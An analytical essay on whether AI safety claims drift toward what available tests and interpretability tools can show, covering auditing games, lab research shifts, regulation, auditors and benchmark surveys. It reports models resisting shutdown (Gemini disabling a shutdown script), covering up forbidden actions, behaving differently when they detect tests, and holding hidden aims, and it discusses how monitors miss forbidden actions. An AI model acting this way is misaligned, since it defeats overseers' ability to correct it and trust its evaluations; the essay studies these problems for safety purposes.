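All of these exercises used aims or behaviours that researchers had planted. An aim that arises by accident in ordinary training may be harder to find.

Researchers usually plant an aim with a short, separate round of training, so they have a copy of the model from just before and can look for what changed. An accidental aim might develop gradually over a long training run, along with thousands of harmless changes. It might not come from any particular set of documents, in which case an auditor would have no suspicious documents to search for. Auditors in an auditing game also keep looking because they know there is something to find, while auditors in a real audit don't know this and have to decide when to stop.

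A model with a planted aim may also deceive more crudely than a real one. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that detects only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would score highly on a benchmark full of such thoughts but fail on a model that deceives strategically. More generally, they worry that models built for an experiment can have quirks that real models lack.

How much this matters for a safety claim depends on how often auditors miss accidental aims. Suppose they find 75% of planted aims. If they found accidental aims at the same rate, an audit that found nothing would lower a 5% suspicion to 1.3%. If they could find only 25% of accidental aims, the same result would lower the suspicion to just 3.8%. Nobody can measure the rate for accidental aims directly without a collection of models known to have developed hidden aims on their own.

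The best evidence that the methods carry over from planted aims to real ones is that researchers have used them to find things nobody planted, such as the test awareness that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 developed in ordinary training. However, test awareness is a fairly simple state that researchers already suspected, while a hidden aim could be almost anything. Planted aims are still useful for rejecting tools, since we have no reason to trust a method with real aims if it can't find planted ones.

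### Two laboratories change their goals

Researchers once hoped to avoid this problem by understanding every part of a network and how it affects behaviour, so they could check that none of it served a hidden aim. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it was no longer pursuing this goal, and Anthropic's team announced a similar shift a year later.

DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It measured progress by how closely the autoencoders could reproduce a model's activations, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the results to be useful. When the team tried the autoencoders on practical tasks, many results were weak. For example, it had expected probes built on them to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders also did no better than the simpler method at suppressing test awareness in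 Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for discovering unexpected things, but that researchers who already know what they're looking for should build a dataset and study it directly.

The team now chooses tasks that it can score and that relate to a real safety problem, and it tries the simplest methods first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the model.

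That worked because the written reasoning was informative, which may be less true of newer models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Lindsey gives this as one reason for the change at Anthropic. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

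Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to explain neural networks fully. It now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Is this drift?

There is a good case that the limits of the available tools changed the goal of interpretability research. The field moved away from seeking full understanding after its tools fell short, though the hazard hadn't changed. Full understanding could in principle support the needed claim that a model has no hidden aim, but a collection of detectors can support only the claim that nobody found the signs they were looking for. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when researchers judge their methods by task scores, the methods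 that survive are those that score well, whether or not they produce understanding. A commenter on DeepMind's announcement complains more broadly that much of the field no longer even tries to do work that could solve misalignment.

The laboratories may also have given up on full understanding too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. An early image network had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but with ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of them are easy to interpret. Cammarata says most neurons are now understandable in much larger models too. If that is right, full understanding is closer than it looked in 2025. Researchers would still have to work out what the neurons do together, since an aim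 could be spread across many neurons that each look harmless.

However, nobody had a method for full understanding to use instead of the partial ones. Researchers used the partial methods to find a real fault in the tests of Sonnet 4.5 before its release, which a programme that might produce results in ten years could not have done. DeepMind's team wants more researchers to do practical work, but it doesn't want everyone to stop pursuing full understanding, which it sees as one approach among several.

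Both laboratories explained what they were changing and why. In an interview with Wiblin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda described the most ambitious version of the field as probably dead. A passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* says that there is no realistic prospect of the "robust guarantees" some people want from interpretability. The laboratories appear to have chosen their research sensibly and lowered their claims openly. This would become drift if companies kept claiming that their models have no hidden aims as though the original programme had succeeded.

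### What the companies' reports claim

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report says that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", not that its models have no hidden aims. It supports this claim with four narrower ones.

| Basis for the claim | How likely the misalignment is on that basis |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | unlikely |
| Experiments with training designed to produce misalignment | somewhat unlikely |
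| The specific training these models received | somewhat unlikely |
| Anthropic's alignment assessment of the models | unlikely |

The conclusion is stronger than any of the four claims that support it. That can be legitimate, because several independent claims can together justify more confidence than any one of them. But the first and last claims are not fully independent. If Anthropic's assessments can't detect a certain kind of aim, they would have missed it in earlier models as well as in the current ones.

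If this conclusion is wrong and a model does have such misalignment, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It also lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. The claim that such misalignment is absent is cautiously worded, and it doesn't depend on interpretability alone.

In the September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic weakened its overall conclusion, rating the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The August report had already discussed this change. Anthropic had become less certain because of reports of incidents in cybersecurity tests, in which people could see what the models had done. It disclosed the change and the reason for it in the card, and still released the model.

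The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports a measure of test awareness based on interpretability. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

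This is a useful measurement, but readers can't tell from it how much to discount the audit. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no information about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Researchers had measured that effect for Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the awareness.

Discarding the affected transcripts wouldn't solve the problem. If 1,000 transcripts contained no misbehaviour, the rule for clean tests would put the rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Discarding the 430 affected ones would raise that limit to about 0.5%. But the situations that would tempt a model to misbehave may also be the ones that look most like tests, so the remaining 570 transcripts could be mostly ones in which even a model with a hidden aim would have had no reason to act on it.

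## Laws and audits that ask for more than tests can show

Anthropic can't show that its models have no hidden aims, so it claims only that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. A company can't reword a legal requirement in the same way. If legislators require evidence that nobody can produce, companies still have to file something, and regulators have to decide whether to accept it.

Seth and Sankarapu argue that rules in many countries already call for more than tests can show. They compared 21 laws, official guidelines and voluntary codes with what outside evaluators can check. They call a safety claim "fragile", even if it is true, when an independent party can't reproduce the check or the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim.

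### How the grading works

The comparison uses a five-level scale of access to a model.

| Level of access | What an evaluator can examine |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model's answers and actions |
| Outside-the-box | Documents about the model as well |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, such as activations |
| White-box | All the weights, the training data and the training process |
| State-embedded | Whatever a state body can obtain with its legal powers |

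For each instrument, Seth and Sankarapu judged what level its accepted evidence assumes. They compared this with the highest level routinely available to four evaluators (the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI) under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They then gave one of three grades:

- green if the evaluators have enough access
- amber if they don't, but a special arrangement such as a secure computer could close the gap
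- red if closing the gap would take tools that evaluators don't yet use at scale.

Sixteen instruments got amber and three got red. Singapore's got a mix of green and amber, and a United Nations resolution got no grade. Seth and Sankarapu's main result is that in all seven "anchor" cases, evaluators lack the access they need to check every claim. The cases come from the European Union, California, Singapore, South Korea, India, the Council of Europe and the OECD.

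The grades don't follow the stated rule, though. Nine of the 21 instruments accept behavioural evidence alone, which evaluators can already get, so all nine should be green, but all except Singapore's are amber. California's law and Article 55 of the EU AI Act both accept a mix of tests and documents, yet one is red and the other amber. Seth and Sankarapu explain that California's law requires claims, such as the absence of hidden objectives, that tests and documents can't verify.

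So the grades compare the evidence with the claims that Seth and Sankarapu find in each text. The comparison is useful, but it depends heavily on how they read the law, and they checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original text. Regrading five amber cases didn't change the result, but they still assumed that the instruments make claims about hidden aims.

Both researchers work at a company, Lexsi Labs, and want evaluators to use more interpretability. This would benefit companies that sell interpretability tools, and they don't say in the paper whether Lexsi Labs sells them. But they propose a voluntary trial, and say that governments should narrow the claims they ask for if the trial fails.

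### What three sets of rules require

| Instrument | What it requires | Type of requirement | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing a high-risk system can interpret its output correctly | Safety property | red |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models test them and reduce serious risks | Process | amber |
| EU code of practice | Developers who sign it decide what risk is acceptable and keep to that | Process | amber |
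| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish safety plans and risk assessments, and report incidents | Disclosure | red |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Companies run a set of tests and fill in a questionnaire | Process | green/amber |

Article 14 comes closest to demanding a safety property. It requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but Seth and Sankarapu point out that it sets no standard of accuracy and no method for checking. A company could offer a saliency map, even though some of those maps barely depend on the network they are meant to explain. The clause also ties the requirement to existing tools with the phrase "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available", so a company with poor tools can argue that it has complied.

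Article 55 does something similar for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Developers must evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art" and must assess and mitigate the risks. The duty becomes stricter as methods improve, but the article sets no limit on how much risk may remain. Companies that sign the code of practice commit to setting their own criteria for acceptable risk and to going ahead with a model only if it meets them. This is the closest any of these rules comes to a safety case, although a company can choose criteria that its tests are able to support.

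SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a plan for managing this risk and follow it, but the law doesn't set a limit on the risk itself. These developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. They can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking their own plan or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

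A developer can therefore comply with SB 53 by accurately reporting that its tests were inconclusive. These duties do not require it to prove that a model has no hidden aim, so the red grade is hard to justify as a description of the law. The grade makes more sense as a warning to readers, who may assume that a company that publishes a catastrophic-risk assessment has shown that the risk is low.

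AI Verify has the best match between claims and evidence. Its tests, which outsiders can repeat, cover properties such as bias and robustness to specified inputs. Seth and Sankarapu praise it for limiting its claims to what behavioural tests can support, yet they mark it down to a partly amber grade for not covering deception or hidden aims, which it doesn't claim to cover.

### Has a disclosure law already lowered its claim?

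California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Seth and Sankarapu say that its replacement, SB 53, kept the claims about catastrophic risk but removed the means of checking them. The hazard hadn't changed, so in one sense this looks like drift.

A lack of measurement tools may not have been the main cause. Seth and Sankarapu note that SB 1047 required methods nobody was using, but companies also had commercial reasons to prefer a more flexible law. The lack of tools also can't easily explain why legislators dropped the shutdown requirement, which doesn't depend on measuring anything about a model's aims.

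A disclosure law can still make drift easier to see, because outsiders can compare a company's published safety plans from year to year. This works only if the plans state the needed claim as well as the tests.

### What the White House auditors will check

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord creates no new legal duties. It calls for four layers of protection, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

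1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

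The auditor's job is therefore to assess the company's controls, not to certify that its models are safe. The White House later described the job more broadly, saying in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that each company would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety".

The companies are to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, but have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for the controls. Auditors may therefore start work before the companies have decided what the controls must achieve. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

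Much depends on how the companies write those standards. Suppose a company uses software that raises an alarm when an AI agent does something forbidden, and its standard requires staff to review every alarm within a day. An auditor picks 59 alarms at random and finds that staff reviewed all of them on time. The auditor can be 95% confident that staff miss the deadline for fewer than 5% of alarms. But the sample contains only actions the software flagged, so the auditor could get the same result even if the software missed nine out of ten forbidden actions.

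To find out what the software misses, the auditor would have to plant forbidden actions and count how many the software catches. If it caught all of 299 planted actions, the auditor could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of actions like those. This is much better evidence about the hazard, though a model might hide its actions more skilfully than the auditor did. Both audits could end with a report that the control works.

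Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers could mistake a narrow audit for a broad endorsement. The accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a firm that helped design its controls, another could hire a stricter firm, and both would have kept the same promise. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships and state in their reports what they left out of the audit. These gaps are real, though Desai's firm sells AI audits and could benefit from tighter rules on who may do them.

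Competition could make the problem worse, because a company that can choose its auditor can choose a lenient one. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Financial auditors have long had a similar problem with the difference between what they can verify and what readers of accounts expect, which researchers call the "expectation gap".

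### Why access isn't enough

Companies have also promised to let outside evaluators look at their operations. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up the difficulty. An evaluator with access still needs a test whose result would differ if the model were unsafe. An evaluator who could read every weight in a model wouldn't know from the numbers alone whether the model had a hidden aim.

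More access does help with some claims. For example, evaluators can use probes only if they can see a model's activations. They also need enough time and the freedom to publish bad results. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluations will produce meaningful oversight.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial that would turn deeper access into evidence. A developer would make a specific claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. Besides the usual refusal rates, it would have to provide three kinds of evidence:

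- a probe that recognises from the model's activations when a request calls for refusal
- an experiment that changes parts of the network to find which ones the refusals depend on
- a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training.

An independent evaluator would repeat the work on a secure computer, with minimum scores set in advance and a fixed computing budget, perhaps one day on a single high-end processor. The evaluator would publish the result even if it couldn't reproduce the work. Requiring three kinds of evidence makes it harder for a developer to pass by training a model to satisfy just one of them.

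The minimum score for the probe would be an AUROC of 0.95. The *AgentDecept* probe would have passed, even though it missed most of the falsification at a 1% false-alarm rate, so the detection rate should have a minimum too.

The trial also wouldn't test the claims that worry Seth and Sankarapu most. They accept only claims that an evaluator can check on a set of held-out examples, which works for claims about refusals but not for the claim that a model has no hidden aim. They disclose this limit, but they are still replacing a needed claim with a measurable one, as they criticise governments for doing. Even for refusals, they expect only probes and smaller experiments on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters to be practical now. Secure computers can't yet handle the full set of experiments on models with more than 405 billion parameters.

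### Should the law ask for more than tools can show?

The best reason for laws and audits to ask for more than tests can show is that doing so could create demand for better tools. Seth and Sankarapu describe three pressures that favour easy measures: companies want to release models quickly, governments want to keep up with other countries, and simple tests are easier to run. Once one government accepts a weak measure, others are likely to copy it. They treat this as a reason to expect the gap to last, not as a proven cause. But if Seth and Sankarapu are right, a law that asks only for what today's tests can show gives companies little reason to pay for better ones.

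Strict regulatory demands have worked in other industries. Drug companies ran larger trials because regulators required them, and EDF and AREVA added a non-computerized protection system to the UK EPR. In both cases the regulator could withhold approval, and scientists or engineers already knew how to meet the demand. Nobody yet knows how to show that a large model has no hidden aim, so a law that required such proof would either block every large model or accept inadequate evidence.

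If regulators accepted inadequate evidence, a company that admitted it couldn't rule out a hidden aim would look worse than one that filed a confident report based on the same tests. Over time, companies would learn to write the confident report. Regulators in many industries avoid this by requiring a sound process, because they know that complete proof is impossible. Seth and Sankarapu accept that some of the gaps they found may be deliberate for this reason.

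They would keep process rules for most purposes, but want legislators to treat claims about bias or specific abilities separately from claims about hidden aims. They also want legal texts to specify how much behavioural tests can establish, much as British nuclear inspectors limit the reliability anyone may claim for software. A company could then admit that its evidence is insufficient, and the regulator could limit the release or require extra safeguards.

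That works only if somebody has the power to impose those conditions. The accord relies on the companies to act on what their auditors find. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the outside evaluator in OpenAI's proposed federal framework couldn't block a release. Anthropic proposed a system modelled on the US aviation regulator, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. That power would give companies a much stronger reason to improve their evidence. To use it against models with hidden aims, however, the government would first need a test that such a model couldn't pass on purpose.

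## What surveys of AI safety tests and arguments show

Individual cases can't show how common drift is, because anyone who believes that tools shape safety claims can find cases that fit. Surveys of many tests or arguments leave less room for cherry-picking, but most compare tests with claims at a single moment, and drift is a change over time. They are therefore better evidence that the conditions for drift are widespread than that drift has occurred.

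### How far the scores are from harm

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks found by keyword search in research venues and preprints. At least two of the researchers checked the coding of each benchmark. The review defines safety broadly, including bias and privacy.

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for known risks with predefined triggers | 170 | 81% |
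| Searches for new forms of a known risk | 33 | 16% |
| Covers a documented problem that safety tests usually overlook | 5 | 2% |
| Searches for entirely unforeseen behaviour | 2 | 1% |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34% |
| Relies mainly on pass-or-fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Uses isolated, single-turn exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Grounds its definitions or proxies in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |

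The last row comes closest to counting how often benchmarks link their scores to harm, but it overstates the number, because a benchmark can take its definition of hate speech from a law without anyone checking that models with worse scores do more harm. Yu and colleagues found few attempts to calibrate scores against real outcomes. The one exception they name, MEDFAIR, ties fairness scores to established measures of clinical performance.

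One way to link benchmark results to real use might be to weight failure rates by how common each type of request is. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Sonnet refused 82.6% of requests for sexual content and 84.7% of requests about violence or extremism, so it looks about equally safe on both. But in a large collection of real chats, 5.93% of requests were for sexual content and only 0.79% concerned violence or extremism. Multiplying these shares by the failure rates gives about 10 harmful answers involving sexual content per 1,000 total requests, and 1.2 involving violence or extremism.

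For copyright, they estimated the loss in dollars by multiplying a model's failure rate by the share of chats that try to get around its safeguards, the share of complaints that reach court, the number of requests and a typical award of damages. A platform with 1,000 daily users would lose roughly $10,000 a year. With a very low award from the same court data, the estimate falls to about $100, and with a very high one it rises to about $1 million. Even this rough estimate depends on court records, and nobody has comparable data for mass-casualty attacks.

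The review is good evidence of a gap between the tests that exist and the claims that are needed, but it doesn't show that anyone changed a claim to fit a test. It also includes an example of the opposite approach, AIR 2024, which started with the risks named in 8 government regulations and 16 company policies and then developed tests for them. The most comprehensive of three earlier benchmarks covered only 71% of AIR 2024's detailed risk categories.

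### Asking a model what it would do

The gap may be especially wide for agents. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) develops the streetlight objection to asking a plain language model what it would do. In the paper's example, a researcher tells a model that a version with more safety training will replace it tomorrow, points out that it could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it will. A real agent would get a stream of information that included lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about an upgrade. It would have to work out that the upgrade meant its replacement, and copying itself would take many steps.

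Psychologists face a similar problem with personality questionnaires. A questionnaire about extraversion is useful only if people who score highly also act more extraverted. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried them out as agents. In another study, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. They call this evidence preliminary. Their objection doesn't apply to researchers who only want to know how well a model predicts human moral judgements.

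Some test designers do claim more. TrustLLM, a widely cited benchmark, presents itself as a comprehensive study of trustworthiness, and according to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young it mentions no general limit on applying its results to agents. This silently substitutes a measurable claim for a broader one. But the substitution may have been there from the start, so it isn't evidence that a claim changed when the tools did.

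### Can one score measure general safety?

A developer who averages many tests to solve these problems can easily interpret the average only if the tests measure the same thing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) checked this for eight benchmarks and 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study with the UK AI Security Institute. Item response theory, which comes from the design of exams for people, estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability at the same time.

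Take a single item, a harmful request that a model passes by refusing. The chance that it passes is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the model's level of whatever the test measures, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the item separates models. Suppose that *b* is 1.

| Model's level (θ) | Chance of passing a sharp item (*a* = 2) | Chance of passing a blunt item (*a* = 0.5) |
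|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 62% |

The amount of information in one answer is *a*²P(1 − P). For a model at level 1, the sharp item therefore provides 16 times as much information as the blunt one. An item that nearly every model passes provides almost none. By choosing the most informative items for each model, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could estimate its score on several benchmarks from about ten items, a saving of 97% to 99%. The shorter test still only estimates the benchmark score, so it supports the needed claim no better than the full benchmark does.

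They then estimated each model's level on each benchmark and looked for common factors, using the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the answers are scored |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | By language models |
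| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | By smaller specialised models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | By matching set phrases |

OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful, so models that do well on HarmBench tend to do badly on it. Five of the other benchmarks reward refusals. A model that refused everything would be useless, but it would average 83% across those five and OR-Bench-Hard.

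A claim that one model is generally safer than another therefore depends on how someone weights the three factors. Strict refusal was almost unrelated to truthfulness, so a developer can't infer one from the other. The factors also don't cover all of safety, because they describe how models differ on eight tests, none of which measures hidden aims or how much a model helps someone in a real laboratory.

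The factors may not be three properties of the models. Each group of benchmarks has its own type of scoring, so some of the pattern may come from the scorers. For example, AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests but ended up in different groups. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their names for the factors are summaries, not validated concepts. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also treats safety tests as measuring different harms rather than a single underlying ability.

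Tests of agents also give conflicting results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks and got three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest model on AgentHarm, but on R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' work, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a model can look safe because it is bad at using tools.

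These results are strong evidence against claims of general safety based on one number. They don't show whether there was drift, because they don't cover what developers claimed or when.

### Ability presented as safety

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety scores measure anything beyond general ability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on standard ability tests into one score for each model, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. Then they calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by ability score. In the table, a higher safety score is always better, and a correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical.

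| Safety test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

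A company could improve its results on the first three tests by training a larger model and present the improvement as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". They say that Google DeepMind reported part of the BBQ bias test as a safety measure, although the test's designers had included that part as an ordinary question-answering comparison. This is the closest any of these surveys comes to documenting drift by a developer. But the last three rows show that ability doesn't explain every safety score, and more capable models did worse on two of the tests.

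A safety test can correlate highly with capability and still be valid, because more capable models may really have fewer accidents, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A low correlation isn't enough to establish validity either. MACHIAVELLI has a low correlation, but it is one of the questionnaires that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticise.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of test. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration (whether a model that is 70% confident is right 70% of the time). One had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, and the other had a correlation of 0.20. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in R-Judge. Scores on its official metric had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but the correlation was only 0.16 when they measured the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared. On the official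 metric, a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models tested.

Wang and colleagues also show that surveys of only a few models can easily mislead. Across seven models, the correlation between AgentHarm and R-Judge scores was −0.64, so the two tests seemed to reward opposite behaviour. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

Comparisons of older and newer models give mixed results. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), later models generally broke fewer safety rules, but the trend was weaker in some model families. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares old and new models from nine product families in the same 40 scenarios. Violation rates fell in five families and rose in four, including by 22.8 percentage points for Grok. Developers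 therefore can't assume that a newer model is safer, and a safety test whose scores improved with every release would deserve some suspicion.

### How many tests have worn out

Drift is more likely when developers lose the tools that supported their old claims, as happened with tests of hacking and AI research. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined how common this loss is. It selected 60 benchmarks from a pool of candidates, many of which came from 61 reports that large developers published between 2022 and 2025, and rated 29 of the 60 as highly saturated.

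Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the standard error of that gap:

index = e^(−(gap / standard error)²).

An index of 0.7 or more counts as high. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the best and fifth-best models get 92% and 90% right. The usual standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, which gives an index of 0.09. But Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, about 32 here, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. This raises the standard error to 7.2 points and the index to 0.93.

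With the full number of questions instead, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category (out of five), although their ranking remained similar. The finding that nearly half are saturated is therefore much less certain than the finding that some are more saturated than others. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant in a simple comparison. Keeping the questions private didn't seem to reduce saturation, though only four of the benchmarks were private.

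Most of these tests measure general ability, and the index measures whether they still separate the top models. A safety test is instead meant to separate models that are safe enough from those that aren't, so it could still be useful if the top five models all scored far below a well-chosen danger threshold. The study supports the premise that developers often lose usable measurement tools, but it doesn't examine what they claimed afterwards.

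### Types of safety argument

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews safety cases instead of tests. It sorts claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven. The types of evidence include test results, expert judgement, formal methods and data from real use. The types can overlap, so one safety case may contain several.

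The most relevant type here is the comparative argument. Lee and colleagues point out that AI systems often replace people or software that nobody formally certified, so developers argue that the new system is no worse than the old one. For driverless cars, this was the claim developers needed to make, because the alternative was human driving. For a new language model, "no worse than the last one" may just be the easiest claim to test. Models could also become much more dangerous over several releases if each were worse than the last by an amount too small to detect.

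Such a classification would make it easy to spot when a developer shifts from "this model can't do it" to "this model adds little to what is already available", but it can't explain why the developer did so.

### How to test for drift directly

None of these surveys follows one developer's safety claims over time as its measurement tools change. *Silent Revision* (2026) covers a closely related topic, undisclosed changes to AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage risk. A direct test of whether claims shift with the tools would also have to match the claims about each model with the tools used to support them. Researchers could do much of this with public system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models.

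1. Choose the developers and hazards in advance, and save dated copies of every system card and safety policy.
2. For each model and hazard, record the needed claim from the policy in force at the time.
3. Have one group of coders rate the claim in the system card, from "ruled out" through "can't rule out" to no claim at all, without seeing the test results.
4. Have another group record which tools the developer used and whether each was new, unchanged, saturated or dropped, without seeing the claim.
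5. Record whether the developer explained any change, and whether it also changed the release or the safeguards.

The sample should also include updates published after a model's release, because a study limited to launch documents would miss some of the evidence. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) counts 1,302 evaluations that developers reported when they released a model and 191 that they reported afterwards.

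If tools shape claims, claims should change more often when a tool changes than when it doesn't. Suppose researchers track claims about four hazards across ten system cards from each of three developers, which gives 108 comparisons between consecutive cards. A tool changes in 36 of them, and the claim moves away from the needed claim in 18 of those (50%) and in 18 of the other 72 (25%). The difference is 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 44. The true uncertainty would be larger because one developer's claims are not independent. A study of this size could detect a strong effect but would probably miss a weak one.

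Comparing hazards within one system card would help to tell drift from a sound response to a more capable model, since the model and the commercial pressure to release it are the same for each hazard. The model's abilities may still differ between hazards, so tools that changed for unrelated reasons would give better evidence, such as when an outside group publishes a new test or finds a mistake in an old one. Researchers should also check whether claims move back towards the needed claim when a better tool becomes available. If developers weaken their claims when they lose a tool but don't strengthen them when they gain one that gives reassuring results, commercial pressure or caution would explain this better than the tools alone.
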